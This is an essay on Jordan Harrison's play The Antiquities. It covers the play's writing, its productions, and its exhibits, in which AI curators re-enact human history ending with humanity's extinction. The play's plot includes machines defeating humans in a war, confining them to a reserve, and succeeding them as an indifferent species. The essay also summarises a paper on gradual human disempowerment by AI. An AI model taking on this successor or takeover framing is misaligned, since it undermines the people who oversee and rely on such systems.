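# The Antiquities: Jordan Harrison's play about an AI museum of extinct humans

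## The play, its author and its productions

*The Antiquities* is a 2025 play by the American playwright Jordan Harrison. Harrison also gave it a much longer name, *A Tour of the Permanent Collection in the Museum of Late Human Antiquities*, and set it about two thousand years from now, when humans have died out and artificial minds run a museum about them. The museum is a virtual space, since its makers have no bodies. Two of the curators, who appear as women from the early nineteenth century, welcome the theatre audience as if its members were also artificial minds visiting the museum. The exhibits are short, dated scenes of human life that the curators have reconstructed and now re-enact. They start in 1816 and move forward, with some new technology in each, to 2240, where the human story ends. The play then goes back through them to 1816. Nine actors play all the parts, 47 by Harrison's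 count, in a little over an hour and a half.

### Harrison and *Marjorie Prime*

Harrison grew up on Bainbridge Island, near Seattle, and went to Stanford in the mid-1990s, where he saw the computer industry take off. He told Rob Weinert-Kendt, the editor of *American Theatre*, in a February 2025 interview that classmates left Stanford early to be among the first people at Google. In 1998 he worked at Amazon, where he watched Jeff Bezos explain on a giant screen how the company would keep track of what people's aunts wanted for their birthdays. Harrison stayed with theatre and studied playwriting at Brown University under Paula Vogel. Technology appeared early in his plays. The programme for Goodman Theatre's *The Antiquities* (2025) describes *Kid-Simple*, in which a teenager invents a machine that hears inaudible sounds. In *Maple and Vine*, a worn-out modern couple joins a community whose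 members live as if it were 1955. He has also written for television, including three seasons of *Orange Is the New Black*, so he had a screenwriting job to defend in 2023.

*Marjorie Prime* is the most relevant of Harrison's earlier plays. He drafted it in 2012, and it opened in Los Angeles in 2014. It was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize for Drama in 2015, became a film in 2017 and reached Broadway in 2025. Marjorie is 85, and her husband Walter has been dead for ten years. For company she has a Prime, an AI that looks like a younger Walter and imitates him. Nothing on stage marks the Prime as a machine, so the audience has to work out from the dialogue that one of the two actors is not playing a human. The dialogue gives this away on the first page, when the Prime answers that he is afraid he doesn't have that information.

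The last scene of Harrison's earlier play *Marjorie Prime* is set in the far future, when the humans are gone and the Primes act out an ordinary family conversation among themselves. Harrison would not call *The Antiquities* a sequel, but he told Natasha Sinha in *An Interview with Jordan Harrison* (2025) that it picks up where the earlier play left off, with artificial beings who dress up as people and try to remember what people were like. Sinha is an associate artistic director at Playwrights Horizons, the New York theatre that staged both plays.

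Harrison first meant to write *Marjorie Prime* with a chatbot, each of them writing one character. Two human actors would speak the lines, and the audience would try to tell which part a human had written. This was a version of the Turing test, the mathematician Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can distinguish its conversation from a human's. Harrison tried working with the chatbot for 48 hours before deciding to write the play himself. He told Weinert-Kendt that its replies were quippy and even sounded a bit personal, but that they never showed any curiosity or energy of their own, and that talking to it got tedious.

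Harrison has given two answers about whether his experiment in writing with a chatbot would go better now. In December 2024 he told Sinha that the technology of 2012 was nowhere near good enough, but that today's certainly is. He then asked himself why he had written *The Antiquities* without it. His best answer was that he believes in embarrassment and ambivalence, including embarrassment that one man's voice should have to stand in for everybody's. A few weeks later he told Weinert-Kendt that an old friend had sent an odd-sounding reply to his invitation to the play. Further down in the email, she explained that her computer had written it without her while she was getting coffee. Harrison was relieved that a missing soul was still so easy to detect, though he expected to be proved wrong within three months. He had not tried writing with a chatbot again.

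The two answers don't fit together very well. According to the first, it is settled that machines can write convincing characters, but according to the second, a careful reader can still detect the machine's authorship. *The Antiquities* needs a bit of both, because its curators have to imitate people well enough to move an audience and badly enough to give themselves away now and then.

### Writing and rewriting, 2019 to 2025

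The Antiquities began in 2019, when Harrison's husband remarked that he had written a lot of plays for four, five or six characters and suggested he try something much bigger. Harrison therefore knew the play's size before he knew who would be in it, which seems to be normal for him. He told Sinha that he rarely knows his characters when he starts. He sees a shape, and in a first draft he worries less about what is in a scene than about how it meets the next one. He was good at mathematics at school and thinks some of that ability has survived. Moving forward in time and then back again also gave him limits to work within, and he finds nothing scarier than being free to write about anything.

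Harrison finished a first draft that same year, about three years before ChatGPT. He is the only source for the date, but he has given it consistently to several interviewers. When he took the first thirty pages to the writers' group at Clubbed Thumb, a New York company that develops new plays, someone there asked, "Wait, we're supposed to believe that AI wrote these scenes?" The play depends on the audience believing this, because the curators are supposed to have written every exhibit, down to the jokes and the awkward pauses. By 2025 the premise was no longer hard to believe. Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that AI was already writing scenes and putting writers out of work.

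Harrison first planned a comedy of misunderstandings, in which the machine curators might conclude, for example, that humans worshipped C-3PO, the gold robot in *Star Wars*. The curators became cleverer as the play was written and rehearsed. In the finished version they understand people rather well, and they know roughly what they can't understand, which includes death, sex, childbirth and what it feels like to be a parent.

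Harrison also cut explanation. One draft explained more about how the museum got its few surviving human objects, which people had thrown away on the way to what he calls, "essentially", internment camps. He decided he didn't want to dwell on such world-building, having explained too much in his early plays. He mentioned the camps in an interview about a discarded draft, so they may not be part of how humanity ends in *The Antiquities*.

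Five years passed between the draft and the first production, partly because theatre is slow and the pandemic made it slower, and partly because a play for nine actors is expensive. Harrison says in the Goodman's programme that he went back over the script from time to time to make sure it had not dated. The exhibits set in the distant future gave him the least trouble, while those close to the present kept becoming outdated. He singles out a near-future scene in which a writer tells her sister she is worried that AI is taking her work. In 2019 that fear struck him as "a little paranoid, a little kooky". In May 2023 he was on a picket line with other members of the Writers Guild, the screenwriters' union, holding a sign that read "Computers aren't writers!" He updated the scene because events had overtaken it.

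Around late 2023, he also binge-read hundreds of articles about AI that he had bookmarked. He was most struck that the people who seemed most aware that AI could destroy humanity were the ones building it fastest, and he named Larry Page, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. His generous explanation to Sinha was that these men might have the temperament of explorers and want to plant a flag on the new frontier even if it turns out to be hellish. His less generous one was that they might be prospectors who want to reach the gold first.

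Harrison's view of AI also changed. He had thought of it as a toy that humans wound up and that might one day turn on them, but by the time of the production he thought of it more as a species that would come after humans, much as humans came after the apes. He told Weinert-Kendt that the Frankenstein version, with humanity as the doctor and AI as the monster that kills him, now seemed "a little bit solipsistic", since the successors would probably be indifferent to the people who made them. The change also affected the play's publicity. After some argument, he and the theatre settled on "post-human" for the description of the play, because the word "artificial" has a bias in it and Harrison doubts that computers five hundred years from now would use it to describe themselves.

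This idea is gloomier in one way, because humans lose their place whatever they do, but calmer in another, and Harrison seems to have worked to make it calm. In a statement quoted in Playbill's *Jordan Harrison's The Antiquities Opens at Playwrights Horizons February 4*, he called the play the product of a fifteen-year obsession with technology and said he has to keep challenging his habit of equating digital with bad. He credited his two directors with pulling him away from that habit.

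The play's title was shortened late in its development. In *Five Tiny Essays About Museums* (2024), written for Playwrights Horizons a few weeks before the first performance, Harrison explains that everyone on the production already used the short title, and that the long one gave away things that audiences would do better to discover during the play. He asks readers to forget the long title, but it remains in use. The Goodman's programme prints it followed by "or, just *The Antiquities*", and Concord Theatricals' *The Antiquities*, the licensing agent's page for the play, keeps it as a subtitle. Harrison also recalls in the essay that he had written about a museum once before. In *The Museum Play*, which had a reading at Playwrights Horizons in 2003, the exhibits come to life and escape, and the visitors end up behind the velvet ropes.

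### Productions and publication

Playwrights Horizons produced the play in New York with the city's Vineyard Theatre and Chicago's Goodman Theatre, because it took all three to pay for a cast of nine. David Cromer and Caitlin Sullivan co-directed it. Cromer had won a Tony Award for the musical *The Band's Visit* and had directed a celebrated production of Thornton Wilder's *Our Town*, in which a dead woman goes back to relive her twelfth birthday. Harrison says his play owes a lot to Wilder's, and that he wanted each exhibit to have the immediacy of that birthday morning.

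Sources give different dates for the New York run. The first announcement, Playbill's *David Cromer, Caitlin Sullivan Will Co-Direct The Antiquities Off-Broadway*, gave 20 January to 2 March 2025. Previews actually began on 11 January, and the play opened on 4 February and was due to close on 23 February. Playwrights Horizons then extended the run by a week, to 2 March, according to Playbill's *Jordan Harrison's The Antiquities Extends at Playwrights Horizons*. The ticketing charity TDF lists 2 March as the closing date, while Vineyard Theatre's *The Antiquities* still lists 23 February. BroadwayWorld's *The Antiquities Off-Broadway Reviews* wrongly puts the opening on 11 January 2024, though it lists the first preview as 11 January 2025. There was no 2024 run, and in July of that year Masseron's *David Cromer and Caitlin Sullivan Will Direct Jordan Harrison's The Antiquities Off-Broadway*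 (2024) announced the world premiere for the following January.

Paul Steinberg designed the New York set, a silver box in which furniture and people came into view with no apparent effort. Harrison likened it to a crystal ball, and he thought it suited an age in which people have things come to them instead of going out to find them. In one exhibit, a granddaughter teaches her grandfather to leave a voicemail on his new iPhone, and the message is heard again in a later scene, after his death. A reader of the script could miss that the theatre recorded the message live each night and played that recording in the later scene, so spectators sometimes heard their own laughter in it.

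The production moved to the Goodman's 350-seat Owen Theatre in Chicago, where it ran from 3 May to 1 June 2025 and officially opened on 12 May. No earlier Chicago staging appears in the records, and BroadwayWorld's *Nine Actors Create Nearly 50 Characters In THE ANTIQUITIES By Jordan Harrison* (2025) describes the show as a world-premiere co-production of the three theatres. Seven of the nine New York actors stayed with the production. Helen Joo Lee replaced Cindy Cheung, and Thomas Murphy Molony replaced Julius Rinzel as the boy.

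Keeping most of the company together helped, because Harrison thinks doubling parts does more than save money. He points out in the Goodman's programme that Layan Elwazani plays a series of young women who are fighting to improve the world and suspect they may lose. Andrew Garman plays a series of doctors and sages, many of them sceptical about technology. Because the characters change every few minutes, the audience follows the performers instead. Still, Harrison would like to see a production, maybe at a college, with a different actor in every part. Concord's licence allows for something like this, since it lists the cast size as flexible and expandable.

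Concord, which owns the play publisher Samuel French, released the script as a 104-page paperback on 18 November 2025. SpeakEasy Stage gave the play its New England premiere in Boston from 6 to 28 March 2026, directed by Alex Lonati, with a new design team.

Burbage Theatre Co is due to stage the next production in its 77-seat house in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Burbage Theatre Co's *Tickets* lists the run as 11 March to 4 April 2027. Burbage Theatre Co's *The Antiquities* gives the year as 2027 at the top and 2026 further down, but it lists the first preview for Thursday 11 March, which matches 2027, since 11 March 2026 was a Wednesday. This appears to be the only production announced so far for 2027. The company's season ends with Michael Frayn's *Copenhagen*, in which two physicists repeatedly revisit a wartime meeting after their deaths.

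## The exhibits from 1816 to 2023: people and the machines they make

The first nine exhibits run from a campfire in 1816 to a lawyers' meeting in 2023. They are very short, and Harrison told Sinha that many of the scenes take up two pages and often catch small moments people might forget even if they had lived through them. Each exhibit contains a piece of technology, and in most of them somebody has died or is about to. New York Theatre Guide's *'The Antiquities' review* lists a mother who dies in childbirth, an inventor with AIDS and a fatal accident, and calls this a shrewd way to underline the stakes.

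The audience meets every group of characters twice. The critic Lou Harry thought the second visits filled in blanks without adding any insight. His criticism seems fair for one or two exhibits but quite wrong for others.

### Mary Shelley's campfire, 1816

The two curators walk into the first exhibit, and Woman 1 becomes Mary Shelley. Woman 2, who is heavily pregnant, becomes Mary's stepsister Claire Clairmont, who is expecting Lord Byron's child. They are around a fire on the shore of Lake Geneva with Byron, the poet Percy Shelley and Byron's physician, whom Harrison calls Thomas Briggs (the physician on the real holiday was John Polidori). Byron suggests they tell ghost stories. Mary lost a baby a few months earlier, and Julia Polinsky's review for TheaterScene (2025) describes her wondering whether fire and lightning could bring back the dead. Mary says she has a story, but the lights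 go down before she can tell it.

The audience waits about ninety minutes for that story, until the return half gets back to 1816. The story begins much like *Frankenstein*, the novel Shelley published in 1818, with Victor Frankenstein using corpses and electricity to make a living creature. Then the monster starts to teach itself, learning faster than the brightest child, and within a fortnight it can do everything humans do with fewer mistakes. Mary explains that Victor called it a monster because he was scared of it, but its real name was Computer. *We Are the Dinosaurs Now* (Torre, 2025) quotes a version in which it kills everyone and then announces that humans have had their day but have no reason to grieve, "for I am what follows you."

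Some of this is in Shelley's novel. Her creature also educates himself quickly, by spying on a family through a crack in a wall and reading books he finds. But he never gets a name, and the novel ends with him grieving over Victor's body and leaving to burn himself to death. Harrison's Mary has the creation succeed its maker instead of feeling remorse. She also uses a word that in 1816 meant a person who did calculations.

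Several critics disliked the change. Schneider (2025), in *"The Antiquities" at Playwrights Horizons*, called it a mangled *Frankenstein* "that only a machine could love", and Off Off Online's review found the name Computer heavy-handed. A good answer to Schneider is that a machine is supposed to have written the scene. TheaterMania notes that the curators care about human history mostly as it relates to themselves, and that they have every incentive to present their triumph as inevitable. Such curators might well find an ancestor in an old novel and give it a gracious closing speech. This answers the charge of heavy-handedness less well, because a human audience has to sit through the symbolism whoever is supposed to have written it. Opinions of the speech differ, and Kevin Baldwin, who found most of the Boston production tedious, wrote in METRMAG (2026) that Mary's monologue was probably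 its high point.

Harrison thinks that people's stories also influence machines. He told Sinha about the magazine articles in which a journalist talks to a chatbot for two hours and it threatens to destroy humanity. He thinks chatbots learned this from science fiction going back to Mary Shelley. If so, a computer that recites *Frankenstein* is repeating a story that people taught it. Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that by the time of the production he no longer thought *Frankenstein* was a good model of what AI will do.

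The central object in the 1816 exhibit is fire, an odd choice for a museum of *late* humanity. Noveck (2025), in *The Antiquities at Playwrights Horizons*, notes that fire predates 1816 by thousands of years, so Harrison's scheme of one technology per scene needs "a little massaging" here. The choice does fit Shelley's novel, which she subtitled *The Modern Prometheus* after the Titan who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans, and Mary means to use fire in her experiment. Curators who see themselves as the last in a line of inventions would also want to start with the first one.

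Mary's friends won't accept the ending of her story. They talk about swimming, warm breezes and pregnancy, and Claire makes a speech in praise of being alive. Tim Sanford, who ran Playwrights Horizons until 2021, calls this speech ecstatic in the theatre's *Loving the Monster* (2025) and says it is hard to imagine anything but a human voicing it. Within the fiction, however, the speaker isn't human, because Claire is Woman 2 in costume. Either the curators understand far more about having a body than they admit, or Harrison has briefly stopped pretending that he isn't the author. Sanford thinks the play's most intriguing question is who wrote it.

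### The boy at the mill, 1910

In the second exhibit, a mill worker has lost a finger to a machine after her attention wandered briefly. "It works faster than me, is the trouble," she says, as quoted by TheaterMania. A man then leaves his ten-year-old son at the mill because the family can no longer afford to keep him. "Well. Goodbye, Tom. I don't expect I'll see you again," he says, as quoted in the *New York Times* review excerpted by BroadwayWorld. In the return half, Tom has lost a finger too. Somebody gives him an artificial one and tells him, "Now you're a machine, too."

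Torre felt that nothing much happened in the first of these scenes, and Schneider objects that Harrison confuses mechanical devices with digital ones, since a machine that bites off fingers is a weak threat compared with AI. The mill machine has no ability to learn and no desires, but the worker's complaint about its speed comes up again in Mary's story, where the monster does human work faster and with fewer mistakes. Tom's finger also matters later, as the first machine part that anyone in the play attaches to a human body. The exhibit depends mostly on its second scene, without which it would be a rather ordinary picture of industrial misery.

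### Stuart and his family, 1978 and 1987

Stuart, a robotics engineer, is celebrating in a bar. "Life! I made a life!" he tells Nadra, the sceptical bartender. His robot can sense and avoid obstacles and learn how to solve a problem. He explains that it does all this with ones and zeroes, according to Third Coast Review's *The Antiquities at Goodman Theatre* (2025). A regular at the bar dials the telephone before he lifts the receiver, one of the play's deliberate errors.

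Critics hear Victor Frankenstein in Stuart's boast, though his delight is closer to that of the scientist in the 1931 film, who shouts that his creature is alive, than to the reaction of the novel's Victor, who runs out of the room in horror. Stuart is the easiest to like of the play's inventors, and nothing he builds in 1978 could hurt anybody.

He is dead by the 1987 exhibit, nine years later, in which his sister, Joslyn, and her young son, Noah, can't sleep. BroadwayWorld's *THE ANTIQUITIES Looks Back from the Future at SpeakEasy Stage* (2026) describes them sitting up together watching the soap operas she has recorded on Betamax, a videotape format that soon lost out to VHS. Joslyn tells Noah that everybody dies. The *New York Times* critic writes that the family buried Noah's "bachelor uncle" that same day, and that nobody needs to be told what he died of. Culture Sauce identifies the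 disease as AIDS. Third Coast Review's critic thought the uncle was still alive and wasting away, but most reviewers put the scene after his death. Polinsky places the burial in the return half, so the two visits to 1987 may fall on different days.

*Jordan Harrison's 'The Antiquities'*, a review in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, calls the 1987 scene the most emotionally resonant of the Boston production, "specific and unhurried in a show that is often neither." The casting probably helps, because in both the New York and Boston productions, one actress plays Woman 1, then Mary Shelley, and also Joslyn. Spectators watch a machine that has never been a mother play a woman who has lost a baby, and later one who has to explain death to her child. Motherhood and death are among the curators' known blind spots. Yet Harrison told Sinha that in rehearsal he wanted to forget about the machines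 and make these scenes as warm as possible, because the frame around them is so cold.

The return half reaches 1987 before 1978, so the audience has already mourned Stuart when it sees him alive for the last time. The script also gives him a sexual partner, whom Concord lists only as "Trick", slang for a casual pick-up. Noveck describes Stuart as closeted and gingerly exploring his sexuality with this man. The encounter probably belongs to the second visit, since the first is taken up with the robot. Chicago Theatre Review's *Allowing Technology to Take Over* (2025) complains that two sex scenes don't advance the theme and are only there to shock. It doesn't identify them, but if Stuart's is one of the two, the complaint seems mistaken. Stuart is nervous about being found out, and the audience also knows about the danger of AIDS, which nobody had heard of in 1978.

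In the strangest speech of these nine exhibits, Stuart also says that medieval people slept in two shifts, with a spell of wakefulness in the middle of the night. Jonas (2025) reports in *Who Do You Think You Are?* that Stuart then wonders whether all human life might be just the waking period before the second sleep. This makes human extinction sound almost restful, and it gives another meaning to Joslyn and Noah being awake together in the middle of the night with a television on.

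### The modem, the students and the smartphone, 1994 to 2008

The 1994 exhibit is the comic one. A father, a mother and their son wait in front of a new home computer while the modem screeches as it connects to the internet for the first time. twi-ny's *Look Alive* (2025) quotes the mother asking, "Did you ever think you'd live in the future?" *The Future's Not Looking Too Bright* (Frank Scheck, 2025) reports that older members of the New York audience laughed at the noise. Culture Sauce compares the family to cavemen around a campfire, and the scene's resemblance to the 1816 exhibit is surely deliberate.

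Nothing bad happens to this family. The second visit depends on what the audience has learned in the meantime, which is why Stage and Cinema's *Theater Review* found the characters' early delight in robots and the internet newly poignant. BroadwayWorld's critic argues from scenes like this one that home computers and video recorders often brought people together, while more recent inventions tend to separate them. The 1987 and 1994 exhibits, in both of which a family gathers around a screen, support this better than the later ones do.

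The exhibit set in about 2000 has the least to do with technology. Some college students sit on the floor and try to remember a friend who died in a car accident, and they meet her mother, Mrs. Wu, a Chinese American immigrant. Third Coast Review interpreted the scene as group therapy. Noveck remembered Cindy Cheung's performance as the "grieving, furious mother" more than anything else she did in the play. Polinsky mentions a blog that someone in the return half keeps for a dead lover, and the blog probably belongs to this exhibit.

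Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that the scene comes from his own life. He included it because it matters to him, and he doesn't claim that an AI two thousand years from now would choose it from all of human history. This is disarming, but it weakens the pretence that the curators chose the exhibits. Noveck was a little bothered that the exhibits set after the twentieth century remain so American, and Harrison more or less concedes that his choice of scenes is biased. He told Sinha that a neutral history of technology would have included a scene in a Chinese sweatshop that makes iPhones. He used his own memories and his nephew's instead, with some embarrassment, and he hopes that being so specific is a kind of generosity.

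In the 2008 exhibit, a grandfather has a new iPhone, and his granddaughter tries to explain the internet to him. They record a message, which Scheck describes as the greeting that callers will hear. That would explain how, as Polinsky reports, somebody can still talk to the grandfather on his iPhone in the return half, after he has died. Harrison calls the recording "the emotional relic" of a person the audience met once. The grandfather was mainly trying to work the phone when he made it, and had no thought of leaving anything behind.

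### Robyn, 2014

Three men at a technology company, Neil, Ramin and Josh, are choosing a voice for a digital assistant. They listen to a series of female voices say the same line, "Where to now? You're the boss." Schneider could scarcely tell the voices apart and had the impression of dozens, though Concord's cast list has six. Off Off Online calls the men Silicon Valley "bros", and the scene seems to begin as a satire on people who take tiny differences between obedient women's voices very seriously.

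Noveck explains that the men build an assistant called Robyn in one scene and that a household uses it in the mirror scene in the return half. The characters in the second scene are ten-year-old Kyle, his father and the assistant, whose name Concord spells "Robin". Kyle has had a fight with his best friend at school and can't tell his father about it, so he tells Robyn.

Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that the program was made "as a tribute to someone's dear sister who passed away". He did not say whose sister she was, but the most likely candidate is one of the three men in the 2014 scene, which would mean that a bereavement was behind the silly business of picking a voice. As far as Harrison's account goes, Kyle's only link to the dead woman is that he is talking to the program made in her memory. The tribute also faintly echoes the 1987 scene, in which a sister mourns her brother, the maker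 of a learning machine.

Kyle is based on Harrison's nephew Wilder, who once agreed with his mother that people should be a little nice to an AI program, but not as nice as to a human. Harrison put the boy in the play because this kind of confusion about machines is personal to him.

The Robyn scenes best support a claim Harrison makes about the whole play. He told Weinert-Kendt that it is too simple to say that machines took the place of humans, because people "reside in" the technology and are inseparable from it. He means that people make machines out of what they care about and leave traces in the ones they use. The grandfather's phone has his voice in it. Robyn exists because somebody missed a sister, and she comforts a child who never knew that sister. Harrison told Sinha that the inventions look like steps towards obsolescence as the play moves forward, but that he forgives them as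 it moves back, because they were also company for a lonely boy.

This may offer little comfort. The grandfather's voice is on the phone, but he isn't there to answer. A tribute to a dead sister doesn't bring her back, and Kyle would probably have been better off with a father he could talk to. These objects preserve evidence that people loved each other, which is worth having, but that evidence can remain after everyone is dead. Ross, in *The Off-Broadway Theatre Review*, also offers a darker reading of Robyn, in which people invite the assistant into their homes and feel safe enough to tell it private things, while it learns from them and records them for later. This reading is compatible with Harrison's view, since if people live on inside the technology, they do so partly because it recorded what they said.

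### The whistleblower, 2023

The last of these exhibits is set in a conference room, after a company has fired a woman who helped build its AI. With her own lawyer present, the company's lawyer offers her $80 million to sign a nondisclosure agreement. She says the AI is showing "four different indicators of sentience" and tells them to ask anyone on her team. The next line is "We're the dinosaurs and this is the meteor," which Schneider and twi-ny both quote.

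She goes from sentience to being alive, and from there to the end of humanity, but neither step follows by itself, since a sentient machine might be harmless and a machine with no experiences might be extremely dangerous. But she is discussing terms with two lawyers, and nobody in the room seems interested in whether she is right. She also insists that she helped to make the machine, repeating as a confession what Stuart cried out happily in the bar forty-five years earlier.

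She signs, according to The Tech, whose critic felt "genuine unease" at the scene. The scene needs no invented technology beyond the AI itself, and an ordinary legal document keeps the danger from the public. When the play returns to 2023, the audience has already seen 2240 and knows that she was right about the outcome, whether or not her reasoning was sound.

The employee's comparison with dinosaurs may not be her own. Woman 1 also makes it in the play's first minutes, when she tells the visitors that humans once had museums for understanding the dinosaurs and that now "they are the dinosaurs". Perhaps the curators found the employee's words in a surviving record and liked them enough to use in their welcome. Or perhaps they knew only that somebody had tried to warn the others, and gave the employee their own line.

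## The exhibits from 2031 to 2240: how humanity ends

After the whistleblower signs, the play moves past the present. The future exhibits run from 2031, when people are losing work to machines, to 2240, when the last people have nearly stopped wanting children. Schneider gives the final year as 2344, but most reviewers give 2240, which also matches Torre's figure of 424 years for the whole tour.

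### The actress and the writer, 2031 and 2032

The first of these exhibits is about two sisters. One is an actress who competes for parts with computer-generated performers. They look perfect, so she is paying to look worse, with surgery and acne injections, according to Schneider. According to Culture Sauce, she also wants a nose like the one Jennifer Grey, the star of *Dirty Dancing*, had before surgery made her hard to recognise. She asks, "What can we do that a digital actor can't?" and answers scars, spots and "a schnoz".

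Her plan probably won't work for long. A program that can generate a flawless face can also generate a flawed one, and its owners will use it that way as soon as flawed faces start getting the parts. Some of her competition already exists. Deadline reported in September 2025 that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress. Later that year, Soloski observed in *The playwright who saw a future that is not human* that technology could now produce believable sound and video of any living person.

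The other sister is a writer, and Harrison had to update her scene. She sits on an examining table and asks a doctor about getting a node, an implant that would connect her brain to a network. TheaterMania quotes her as saying, "I'm like the only writer who hasn't done it yet," and then, "It's this or I can't work anymore." Schneider adds that one writer who already has a node has won a National Book Award.

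Schneider and TheaterMania both date the writer's consultation to 2032, a year after her sister's surgery. The scene may belong to the return half, because critic Jonathan Mandell, in an excerpt on BroadwayWorld, counts only three future scenes before the reliquary. If so, by the time she asks for her node, the audience already knows what nodes lead to.

The writer's reasons all concern other writers. The first few people with nodes have an advantage, which disappears once every writer has one. By then nobody can give hers up without falling behind, and the whole profession has had surgery to compete much as it did before. Each writer's decision makes sense given what the others have done, and nobody has to force her. Nor does the outcome depend on any machine having goals of its own. TheaterMania's critic found this the most unsettlingly plausible moment in the play. It reminded him of the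 political strategist Steve Bannon, who had just predicted on a podcast that AI enhancements would be available within a decade and that people who declined them would be on the road to serfdom.

The actress tries to sell what machines lack, while her sister, the writer, tries to become more like a machine. Harrison follows the writer's strategy into the later exhibits. According to Soloski, one of the museum's guides describes human devices as prostheses meant to make people cleverer and less mortal, and so more like the guides. Tom's artificial finger in 1910 replaced one he had lost, but the writer has no injury to repair and is trying to keep up with her competitors.

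### The resistance, 2076

By 2076, humans are losing a war against machines. People are now called "organics" and their enemies "inorganics". The exhibit follows a small band of guerrillas, named in Concord's cast list as Blake, Paz, Rima and Len. According to Schneider, they have to cut the node out of one of their members before she can go on a covert mission. Noveck explains that the device people welcomed in the earlier scene now makes its users targets, presumably because a networked implant reveals its user's location. In New York, Layan Elwazani played both the woman with the node and the 2023 whistleblower who warned the lawyers about the AI.

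The Tech reports a killing in this exhibit that other reviewers leave out. A modified child kills an unmodified woman and declares that "the smart ones embraced the improvements." This is the writer's reasoning from 2032 without her doubts. She was afraid of being left behind, and the child thinks those left behind had only themselves to blame. The child also complicates the war, since a human with an implant is fighting, or at least killing, for the machines.

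If the mission fails, the guerrillas may have to accept the machines' offer of a reserve of farmland, where people can relearn how to grow crops and keep animals. Harry, in *'Antiquities' examines extinct human race*, calls this a plan to exile humanity, and TheaterMania calls the place a reservation, a word with a grim history in the United States. It is still a strange offer from a side that is about to win, and it seems the machines are more interested in getting people out of the way than in killing them.

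Len thinks people could make use of such a life. In a speech that twi-ny quotes at length, he imagines them remembering the plough and the candle, and becoming religious again because they will want to explain storms. Their children will grow strong outdoors and learn to hate the inorganics. He admits it may not happen in his lifetime, but he says, "We made the computers and we'll destroy them." Twi-ny sees a possible glimmer of hope in this, then wonders whether these are famous last words.

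Critics liked this exhibit least of the three. Off Off Online found it pulpy and couldn't tell whether Harrison meant it seriously or was making fun of an AI's attempt at science fiction. Noveck noticed parallels with the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity. Parody would explain the clichés, but it would also make the war hard to believe, and the rest of the extinction story depends on that war.

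### The last people, 2240

The guerrillas evidently lost. In 2240, the last people live on the reserve, dressed in rags under a baking sun, and churn butter by hand. Len was right that humans would go back to old tools, but after 164 years they haven't grown any stronger. Schneider blames them for handing so many tasks to machines over the centuries that they must now relearn them all. Losing these skills also made the earlier surrender more likely, since people who have forgotten how to farm can't easily give up the machines that feed them.

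A young man suggests to a woman that they have sex to save the human race. She tells him it is over. David Roberts's review for Theatre Reviews Limited (2025) quotes from her speech: "Stomped across the world like it was ours. Now it's theirs." Scheck reports that the sex turns out to be pleasurable anyway. The couple seem to rediscover pleasure as a good reason for having bodies, while doubting that there is much point in having children.

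Noveck describes these people as waiting for fertility to fall far enough for the species to die out. Torre thought that machines were hunting humans to extinction by 2240, but most accounts of the exhibit include no hunters, and she may have been thinking of the 2076 exhibit. In the other accounts, the machines defeat humans, confine them and leave them to dwindle.

A population shrinks more slowly than the play might suggest. If women have one child each on average, every generation is about half the size of the last. About six generations fit between 2076 and 2240, which would cut the population to roughly a sixty-fourth, so a million survivors of the war would still have more than 15,000 descendants. A low birth rate could therefore reduce humanity to its last few people by 2240 only if the war had already killed nearly everyone or people had almost stopped having children. Third Coast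 Review does say that few humans are left in 2076. The woman may also be right about the numbers, because one baby can't restart a species.

### What the story leaves out

The Tech makes the best objection to all this. It accepts the line from Mary Shelley's monster to the chip in the writer's head, but thinks the play skips a lot of middle ground between AI taking writers' jobs and human extinction. It also finds 2076 too tidy, as if Harrison had borrowed it from a dozen films. TheaterMania concedes that Harrison gives only the faintest outline of the hostilities, but finds the path "clear and believable" and thinks audiences will fill the gaps with their own worst fears.

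TheaterMania is right about the part of the path that Harrison dramatises. He shows why an actress loses work and why a writer lets a doctor put a machine in her body, and both are easy to believe. He also shows people losing a war and, much later, losing interest in having descendants. But nearly everything a sceptic would ask about happens in the forty-four years between the writer's consultation and the war. Somebody must have given machines control of weapons, or failed to stop them from taking it. Governments must have acted or collapsed, and most of the world's people must have died or gone over to the other side. An audience's worst fears can make these events frightening but can't explain what caused them, and the play doesn't explain why the machines fought.

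The play leaves less unexplained between 2076 and 2240. The machines' offer explains how people came to be on a farm, and a long defeat could plausibly leave them without much hope. It is less clear why they would all stop wanting children, since people have kept having them through wars, famines and captivity.

Harrison left the gaps on purpose. He told Weinert-Kendt that he likes to keep things "soft-focus around the edges", and that after a hundred productions of *Marjorie Prime* he doubts many people worry about whether its Primes are robots or holograms. He cut the internment camps for the same reason, though the reserve of 2240 looks rather like a milder version of them. His comparison is limited, because *Marjorie Prime* works equally well either way, but whether *The Antiquities* seems to describe a real danger depends a good deal on how the war started.

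The story could also work without a war, though Harrison and his critics don't seem to mention this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence as AI improves bit by bit. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need human workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less incentive to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. Changes in each institution also put pressure on the others, and no AI has to rebel. The writer in 2032 would fit this argument well, because she accepts the implant to keep her place in an economy that is ceasing to need her. The process could end with the tired couple of 2240, and the guerrillas would be unnecessary. But the paper is mostly about institutions, while Harrison shows private people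 and hardly any government, so it can't be taken as the missing explanation of his plot.

The theatre blog Broadway & Me (2025) came close to the same idea. In its account, people in every era give up a little more control in exchange for new technology that they expect to make life easier or longer. A BroadwayWorld critic added in 2026 that humanity also dies from a loss of empathy and people's gradual detachment from one another. This fits the couple on the farm better than the guerrillas, who are risking their lives together.

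### A prediction or a warning

Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that the indifferent successors he expects "just will be the next chapter", which they will write for themselves whether or not humans are there. He also wonders when people will have changed so much that the word "human" no longer fits them. He suspects his great-grandparents would hardly recognise subway passengers staring at their phones. On this view, people could disappear without anybody killing them, and the node would be one of the ways it happened.

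The war of 2076 fits this view badly. Whitney (2026), reviewing the Boston production, understandably concluded that AI had "grown to hate its creator", as Frankenstein's monster did. But an indifferent species might still fight people who got in its way, much as farmers clear a field without any feelings about the mice. The offer of a reserve supports Harrison's reading a little, as does the exhibit's plainest call for hatred, which comes from Len, a human who wants to teach children to hate.

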